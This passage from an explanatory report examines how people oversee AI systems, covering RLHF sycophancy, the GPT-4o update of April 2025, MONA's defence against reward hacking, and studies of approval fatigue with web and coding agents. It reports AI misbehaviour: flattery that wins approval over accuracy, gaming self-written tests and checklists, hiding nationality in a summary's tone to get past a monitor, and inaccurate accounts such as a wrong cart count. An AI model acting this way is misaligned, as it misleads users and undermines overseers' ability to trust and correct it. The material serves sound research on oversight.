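The three models that could solve the mazes involved the person mainly when the person had the shorter route. Command R, which usually couldn't solve them, showed no such pattern. But Command R might look more cooperative than GPT 5.6 Sol if only their overall rates were compared, because averaged over the three conditions, it involved the person in 42.5% of its first moves and GPT 5.6 Sol in 27.5%.

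When the models did involve the person, they kept some control. None of them ever handed over the first move without suggesting a direction.

The person's advantage in this experiment came from their position on the map, not from greater skill or knowledge, and the models could calculate it from the prompt. The prompt called the partner a "teammate" and never said it was human. All four players co-wrote the paper, and Li and colleagues treat the results as descriptive because the experiment included so few people and models.

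An expense machine would have a harder task, because nothing in a claim shows how good the clerk is, so it would have to estimate that from the clerk's past answers. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same claims with two clerks, one who catches 60% of errors and one who catches 20%, and letting it see each clerk's record. With the costs used earlier, the confidence level below which the model asks should fall from about 96% with the first clerk to about 88% with the second.

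## What happens when a machine is trained on its overseer's approval?

A machine can use a record of its clerk's answers to learn when to ask. If the company also trains it on the approvals in that record, the machine learns to produce whatever the clerk approves, which isn't always what the expense rules require.

Suppose the expense machine can handle claims in two styles. In the plain style, it points out what is missing and often asks for another document. In the confident style, it settles the claim at once and gives a smooth justification.

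| Style | Right | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 80% |
| Confident | 70% | 88% |

Training on approval picks the confident style and loses 20 percentage points of accuracy.

This clerk still approves right answers more often than wrong ones in both styles. The figures fit someone who approves 85% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones in the plain style, and 94% and 74% in the confident style. Such feedback would make a machine with only one style more accurate, but it does damage here because the machine can also win approval by switching to the confident style, where the clerk misses more errors.

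A small gap in approval can produce a large change in behaviour. Under the RLHF objective described earlier, which rewards approval but penalises departures from the original model, the best policy multiplies the odds of the confident style by e^(gap/β). If the reward is the approval rate, the gap is 0.08. A machine that starts by using both styles equally then ends up using the confident style 69% of the time with β = 0.1, and 98% of the time with β = 0.02.

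### Which limits can better methods fix?

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted the problems of RLHF into two kinds. They call a problem tractable if developers could address it with better methods while still using RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a different approach. These are the problems they list for human feedback itself:

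| Problem | Label |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are unrepresentative or hard to instruct well | Tractable |
| Some evaluators have harmful biases, which models may flatter | Tractable |
| A malicious evaluator can poison the data | Tractable |
| Evaluators make simple mistakes when rushed or inattentive | Tractable |
| Evaluators don't see everything that matters | Tractable |
| The examples people rate don't match real use | Tractable |
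| People can't judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental |
| Models can mislead evaluators | Fundamental |
| Better feedback costs more, and budgets are limited | Fundamental |
| Detailed feedback takes more effort than simple feedback | Fundamental |

One example of the problem of limited information is a robot hand whose trainers watched flat images of a three-dimensional scene. They approved when the hand seemed to grasp an object, and it learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping on the screen. A second camera might have solved this, so the label "tractable" seems fair.

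More information doesn't always help. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Saunders and others in which people with unlimited time to check model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors.

The survey also describes how comparisons can hide a better option. Suppose one kind of answer is always worth 1. Another is worth 10, but evaluators recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise score it 0. The evaluators' own scores for the second kind average 4, yet it loses 60% of the comparisons.

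According to the survey, the boundary between tractable and fundamental problems is soft, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, falls on both sides of it. The survey classes evaluators' biases as tractable but a model's ability to exploit them as fundamental. When it was written in 2023, it described the extent to which RLHF caused sycophancy as unclear. Later that year, Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Part of the cause therefore lies in the human judgements collected before training.

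### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

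The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

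The expense machine shows how an extra signal could do this. Suppose its reward is a weighted average of accuracy and approval. With 40% of the weight on accuracy, the plain style scores 0.84 and the confident style 0.81. If a new approval signal reduces the weight on accuracy to 25%, the scores become 0.825 and 0.835. The confident style scores higher whenever the weight on accuracy is below about 29%.

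OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account gives no results for the same update without the thumbs data. The data probably contributed to the sycophancy, but we can't tell from the account how much. The company also noted that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But those tests also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were poorly suited to finding a fault in that signal. Casper and colleagues had warned that if developers use human approval both to train a model and to evaluate it, the same errors will affect both. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results from users.

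Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. An earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, so this change will help only where users eventually discover that they got bad advice.

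### How people rate agreeable assistants

Experiments published since then have found that people tend to rate agreeable assistants more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher on average, both in hypothetical situations and in live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic model more. The invented rise from 80% to 88% approval is a similar relative increase (10%), although approval rates and quality ratings are different measures.

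People may prefer a sycophantic assistant without thinking its advice is better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each talked briefly to three assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked the other assistants to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

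In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both accuracy and approval for the same assistants. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two others were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly, and a baseline version had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer on factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

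The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Another 198 people each used one of them to get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. But which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails.

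Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the baseline. The baseline was already quite agreeable, so users may have penalised disagreement without rewarding extra flattery. But each version had only about 50 users per study, so a small benefit from flattery could have gone undetected.

The accuracy figures come from separate factual tests, and the policy questions have no agreed right answer, so the study doesn't show that people rewarded wrong answers. The low ratings for respect suggest that an assistant that disagreed more tactfully might regain some approval without becoming less accurate.

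### When tired approval becomes training data

Agents may also ask the same person for approval many times a day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that weak oversight could then reinforce itself. A tired overseer approves plans without reading them closely, and the company treats those approvals as signs of success. Training makes the agent produce more of what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful checking even less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever the company measures approval but wants well-checked, correct actions.

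Suppose the expense clerk, when alert, approves 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in either style. The plain style then gets 87.5% approval and the confident style 72.5%. When the clerk is tired, the plain style gets 80% and the confident style 88%, as before. If the company trains on all the approvals together, training favours the confident style once more than about 65% of the judgements come from tired hours. If confident answers also lead the clerk to read less, training towards that style makes more of the judgements careless, and those judgements favour the confident style further.

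| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Long periods of approving weaken people's checking | Research on monitoring supports this, as do early studies and self-reports from users of coding agents |
| Companies train on the resulting approvals | OpenAI and Meta have trained on chatbot users' reactions, but training on tired approvals of agents' actions is an assumption |
| Training favours whatever wins approval | Preference data and the GPT-4o case support this for agreeable answers, but for easily skimmed plans it is conjecture |
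| The new outputs weaken checking further | People do mistake fluent writing and citations for signs of accuracy, but a further decline after retraining is conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". A company could test whether it occurs by recording how long each approval took and comparing a model trained on all approvals with one trained only on careful ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, similarly suggest that stress could change which chatbot answers paid raters prefer, for example by making immediate emotional validation more attractive. Like the shared blind spots described earlier, a shift that stressful working conditions cause in many raters at once wouldn't average out, and checks of agreement between raters may miss it. This too is a hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label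 harmful content, and much less comes from those who rank ordinary answers. The paper sets out predictions and a plan for a pilot study to test them.

### Copying decisions that people made with a model's help

A company can also train on people's final decisions instead of their approvals. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, modelled what happens when it does so repeatedly. The company releases a model, people make decisions with its help, and the company trains the next model to copy those decisions. If u is the quality of the current model, and Δ(u) is the quality of people's decisions when they use it, then a next model that copies them perfectly has quality Δ(u). The process stops changing at a stable point, where

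Δ(u) = u

If people improve on the model, each new version is better than the last. If they make its decisions worse, each version is worse.

The clerk from the earlier section on measuring oversight catches 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right decisions. With a machine of accuracy a, the accuracy after review is

Δ(a) = 0.95a + 0.4(1 − a)

Retraining a machine on decisions the clerk has reviewed helps a poor machine but slightly harms a good one. If the first machine is 70% accurate, its decisions are 78.5% accurate after review. Training the next machine on those reviewed decisions raises accuracy after review to 83.2%, and another round raises it to 85.7%. If the first machine is 90% accurate, accuracy falls to 89.5% after review and to 89.2% after one round of retraining and review. Both approach h/(h + f), which is 88.9% for this clerk, where h is the share of the machine's errors that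 the clerk corrects and f is the share of its correct decisions that the clerk wrongly changes.

This example has one stable point because the clerk's catch and false-override rates stay constant. If those rates change with the machine's accuracy, there can be several. Suppose people improve any machine that is more than 80% accurate, but a worse one confuses them so much that they make it less accurate still. A machine that starts at 82% will then become more accurate, and one that starts at 78% will become less accurate. In both cases the machine comes to match the staff's decisions, so the company can't tell improvement from decline without an independent measure of accuracy.

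To estimate Δ for a real task, Sühr and colleagues had people choose which of 18 items to pack into a knapsack to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each participant had three minutes for each of ten problems. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could score every answer as a percentage of the highest possible value. They analysed data from 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed the study, excluding those who had reloaded the page or used the back button.

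| Help available | Model's own score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% |
| Weakest model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Strongest model | 92% | 92.6% |

People improved greatly on the weakest of the six models but by only about half a percentage point on the strongest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that repeated retraining would settle at about 92%.

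The researchers inferred this from the six scores and did not retrain a model on the participants' decisions. They trained all six models on optimal solutions because retraining would have required several rounds of experiments. A model trained on people's decisions could make different mistakes from these six, and people might respond to it differently.

Even if the inference is right, the result is modest, since 92% is only about one point above what people achieved alone. A company that measured only the model's agreement with its staff would see nothing wrong at that level, even though it would be losing 8% of the possible value.

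Some of that loss was avoidable. The screen showed the value of both the participant's solution and the model's, yet people sometimes submitted the worse one. Automatically taking the better of the two would have raised the stable point. Bonuses for better solutions made no significant difference. An expense office would find it harder to pick the better of two decisions, because a claim doesn't come with a number for comparing them.

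### Checking approvals against independent outcomes

A company can find out whether overseers are approving inaccurate decisions by having someone else determine which decisions were right. Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on preferences can be part of oversight only if the company audits approvals against independent measures. Sühr and colleagues recommend that outside experts verify medical diagnoses, or that hospitals follow up with patients, before a model is trained on those diagnoses. At a minimum, they would train models only on decisions that are probably correct.

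Such an audit needs few answers if the problem is large. In the example at the start of this section, 96% of the approved plain answers are right, compared with 75% of the approved confident ones. By the sample-size formula used earlier, auditing about 42 approved answers in each style would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the auditor has to think of comparing the two styles. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but hadn't made it an explicit part of its hands-on tests.

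Audits also depend on outcomes that someone can observe, which are missing for decisions such as refused loans.

### Helping evaluators with AI critiques

When outcomes are missing or late, a second AI system could criticise each answer before the evaluator rates it. Checking a specific objection, such as "the invoice date is after the trip", is often easier than searching a whole expense claim for errors.

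Suppose a critic helps the clerk catch half of the errors that now get through in each style. Approval of the plain style falls from 80% to about 78%, and approval of the confident style falls from 88% to 77%, so the plain style narrowly wins. But if the critic finds half of the missed errors in plain answers and only a fifth of those in confident ones, the confident style still leads by 84% to 78%. A critic is therefore most useful if it finds errors that people tend to miss, but it may not find them if its developers trained it on the same people's approval.

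It also matters who or what helps the overseer judge an action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn in *MONA* that letting an agent explain why its own action is good can make it easier for the agent to win undeserved approval. They also warn that if the overseer relies on a more powerful predictor, it may correctly predict that an action will score well without indicating that the action does so by cheating. The overseer then approves the cheating without understanding it.

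### MONA: rewarding each step by its prospects

Agents that take several steps can also use an early step to make later evaluations easier to pass. Suppose the expense machine first writes the checklist by which the clerk will grade its decision. The clerk gives a thorough checklist 0.8 and an easy one 0.7. The machine's decision then scores 0.7 on the thorough checklist and 1.0 on the easy one. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the machine to maximize its total score, which is 1.5 with the thorough checklist and 1.7 with the easy one, so the machine learns to write easy checklists. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want.

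MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method from Google DeepMind that removes the incentive to plan such tricks. Ordinary training chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval of the step's prospects

The overseer judges how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing its results. In the example, MONA compares only 0.7 and 0.8, so it learns to write the thorough checklist. The clerk doesn't need to notice that easy checklists lead to inflated scores later. TAMER also ignores future rewards and relies on the trainer's foresight.

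Farquhar's team tested MONA in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning points if the program passed those tests. The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, so poor programs passed them. With MONA, it earned lower scores during training but did better on tests it hadn't written.

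In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but wrote that an English teacher with the same income and expenses had "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA model's were unaffected.

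The model used a hidden code when a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but it also used the code in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment shows that training can produce hidden reasoning, but not that the monitor caused it.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that blocked the camera with one box could push both into the hole and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using the original team's released data, that an ordinarily trained neural network cheated in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%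 of runs.

### What MONA gives up

MONA agents learn only plans whose steps look promising to an overseer, so they miss good plans that nobody understands in advance. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that at first looked like a blunder to experts but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Partly for this reason, they advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes developers could usually still detect and correct. They intended it for later systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

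MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, an agent can write a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. Flattery also takes only one step, so an agent trained with MONA would still choose the confident style in the expense office. Developers have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, and then improve the overseer's judgement by other means.

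One such method, which Liang and colleagues proposed to reduce sycophancy, is to show evaluators the simulated outcomes of an answer before they rate it. But Farquhar's team found that using outcomes can bring back multi-step cheating. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement of each summary with the result that a frozen copy of the model achieved using it. The model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because this influenced the copy's decision. A company can safely use outcomes to audit its overseers, but it may lose MONA's protection if it uses them in the approval of each step.

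The quality of the approval also poses a practical difficulty. Farquhar's team found that an agent in Camera Dropbox could still do well with inaccurate approval if allowed to plan a few steps ahead, but planning further ahead also made cheating more likely. Heath tried approval from a learned model, which is closer to what a company could build. The model gave higher rewards to actions that were more likely to be part of intended behaviour and less likely to be part of cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

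Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have had too little practice. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. A full-length run with the same approval model would show whether the agent learns the task, learns to block the camera, or still does neither.

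## Can people oversee an agent that takes many steps?

MONA needs an overseer who can judge every step, and an agent built on a language model may take dozens or hundreds of steps to finish one job. Suppose the company replaces its expense machine with an agent that settles the expenses for a business trip. The agent searches the employee's email for receipts, matches them to card payments, converts the currencies, fills in the claim and sends the transfer. The clerk then has to judge a sequence of perhaps 50 actions.

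If each action has a 99% chance of being right, all 50 actions in a trip are right only about 61% of the time. A clerk who corrected 40% of the errors and introduced none would raise that to about 74%, but would have to review all 50 actions for every trip. Errors also spread. If the agent picks the wrong exchange rate at step 5, every later total is wrong, although each later step looks fine by itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls a mistake that an agent keeps and reuses "contamination".

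Two systems with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Agents also work faster than people read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than their overseers can review, which gets worse when several agents work together. Many companies avoid the problem by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

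Even if irreversible actions are rare, an agent is likely to take one in a long enough run. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents belonging to Anthropic's customers. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of 100-action runs would contain at least one. The true figure could be quite different, because irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs and one of Anthropic's Claude models classified the actions.

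### Three studies of people checking a web agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. The agent logs its plan, actions and reasons, with screenshots. The researchers ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

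In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations.

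The errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the child price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

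People's idea of a correct result also changed during the task. Some added dishes to their order after seeing the menu. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation. One wanted the average, one the highest price, and one only weekend prices. Another person saw that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was good enough, much as the expense clerk might accept a €3 error.

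Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants could still see the full log while judging whether finished answers were right.

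| Display | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent visited the right sites in a sensible order, but not that it misread one of them. With the specification, by contrast, participants lost track of how the agent had reached its answer and went back to the full log more often.

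These percentages are too uncertain to rank the displays. The difference between 39% (9 of 23 judgements correct) and 65% (15 of 23) isn't statistically significant, even assuming the judgements were independent. Each display also came with its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones.

The third study was better controlled. The researchers built a display that combined the specification with the log, where clicking on a requirement or assumption led to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each used this display and the ordinary log, with tasks balanced between the two. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

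| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The new display barely changed overall accuracy, which rose from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18). This gain came entirely from accepting two more right answers, so people did not catch more errors. With the new display, they were faster when they correctly found an error (−0.65), but when they missed one, they were more confident that the wrong answer was right (0.85).

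The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for the gain in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes it. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people. By the sample-size formula used earlier, reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 73% to 77% would take about 1,700 judgements with each display, and this study had 48.

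Groups of 12 can still show how oversight fails. If three out of six people overlook an invented price, that is a real problem, even though the usual rate could be 30% or 70%. Groups this small can't show that a display doesn't improve accuracy, or that one display is better than another. These participants had also used agents before and knew they were supposed to look for errors, so ordinary users might catch fewer.

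### Silent errors and visible ones

A larger experiment suggests that people check closely mainly when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the checks fail, or had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily recognised faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

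These people made an effort, but they either ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect or saw evidence of it and misread it. Similarly, a clerk can't find a wrong exchange rate by checking that a claim's columns add up. Counting an overseer's clicks or minutes is therefore a poor way to measure oversight.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other people, some of whom described how their checking lapsed. One person checked the agent's work at first and stopped once it seemed reliable. Others checked less when they were in a hurry or the task mattered little, which can be a sensible use of time. But some realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One of them noticed when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

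### What experienced users do

In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. In a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

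Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used at the start, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical reading, in which experienced users grant agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They still let 91% of turns run without interruption.

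The figures fit both readings because they don't show how many turns needed an interruption. If experienced users set harder tasks and twice as many of their turns go wrong, a rise from 5% to 9% means that they stop a slightly smaller share of the turns that go wrong. Also, not every interruption is a correction. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive.

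Experience may not have caused the change either. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months are heavy users, and they may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start. Following the same people over time would help settle this, as would grading a sample of turns that nobody interrupted.

Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. That explains the difference, but it still means that complex tasks get less checking even though they have more to check.

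### Approval fatigue and the automatic checker

People who must approve many actions often stop paying attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone couldn't show whether people were reading the requests, so Anthropic ran a test with a known right answer.

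The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The company also gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses a language model to allow or block an agent's actions.

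| | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Automatic checker | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

The checker stopped 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped only 6 that the checker allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing to the checker.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in agent oversight so far. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the researchers randomized when that command appeared, some of the drop could reflect differences between the testers, since those who click through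 requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its subscribers, so it had a reason to present manual approval unfavourably. The testers also had little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs. Developers working on their own company's systems might catch more dangerous commands, though they would also see them far less often and may expect them less. Even if real users caught three times as many as the testers did, they would stop only about 41%.

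Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and a language model did the grading.

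The checker's performance depends on the test. In its earlier account, Anthropic reported that the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The checker also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At those rates, the checker stops about 8 of the 10 and wrongly blocks about 40 harmless ones. This checker fails the earlier test of whether oversight increases the number of right decisions. But the agent usually needs one more attempt after a wrong block, while a dangerous action could destroy a month's work, so the checker is still worth having.

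The comparison was with how people usually behave, and the earlier account acknowledged that someone who carefully reviews every action might be less safe after switching to the checker. Anthropic made auto mode the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The testers' results give little reason to think people will do this well unless such reviews are rare enough to get their full attention.

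### Losing the skill to oversee

An overseer who no longer does the work may gradually lose the ability to judge it, and unlike fatigue, this loss doesn't pass after a rest. Bainbridge made this argument about control rooms, and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to agents. They add that people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skill. For example, a clerk who has never settled a foreign claim by hand may not know to check the exchange rate.

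The evidence for agents is still limited. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar reports, as well as early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of this evidence measures whether people become worse at finding an agent's errors. Researchers could measure that in the trials described earlier that take a machine away from some of its users, if they also gave those users the agent's work to check.

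Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise during a long plan. This difference makes the job harder, but people might still learn it. A stronger reason to doubt that they will adapt is that agents keep changing, so an overseer who has learned where one version fails may have to start again with the next.

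### Asking people to judge fewer things

Overseers with limited attention may do better with fewer decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending every action for approval can be less safe than sending only some. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a filter picks out 50 that include 8 of the harmful ones. If the clerk catches 60% of the harmful actions when reading 50 actions but only 20% when reading all 500, the clerk stops about 5 with the filter and 2 without it. The asking rule from earlier gives the wrong threshold if it doesn't account for this fatigue. The result comes from a model rather than from observing people, so it doesn't show how many actions a company's own clerks can review well.

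People can make fewer decisions by approving a plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. People evidently engage more with plans, but they may reject many of them because they prefer another approach. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't show that they catch more errors.

People also can't tell from a plan what will go wrong when the agent carries it out. In the aquarium task, looking up the prices and comparing the totals was a good plan, but the agent made its error when it couldn't find one of the prices. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. Approving plans therefore works best when combined with a check for departures from them.

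Another option is batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes at once, so the reviewer can see how they fit together. For the business trip, the clerk would see the completed claim beside the receipts before the transfer goes out. This is only safe if nothing in the batch takes effect before the review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review but offer no experiment comparing it with step-by-step approval. In the inventory game described earlier, people who could guide the language model only every four periods didn't improve on its results, which gives some reason for caution.

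### Keeping overseers alert

Overseers could record their own view before they see the agent's. People did this with single predictions in the best of Green and Chen's arrangements, but it takes a lot of time and effort for longer work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 12 people experienced in grading student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most started by grading every answer themselves and comparing the results. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless.

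Forming an independent view of everything in a 50-step job would mean doing the job. The clerk could instead write down beforehand what a correct claim must include, such as a receipt for every hotel night and the exchange rate on the day of payment. The clerk would need to revise that list if the trip turned out to be unusual, just as people in the first Microsoft study changed their orders after seeing the menu. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that make them think first.

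Planted errors show whether an overseer is still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment in effect planted one error for each of 1,053 people, and it revealed a problem that the 97% approval rate suggested but couldn't confirm. The experiment didn't test whether planting errors makes people more watchful. Measuring one person's attention also takes many planted errors, and clerks who know that their score counts may look only for the kind of error that managers tend to plant.

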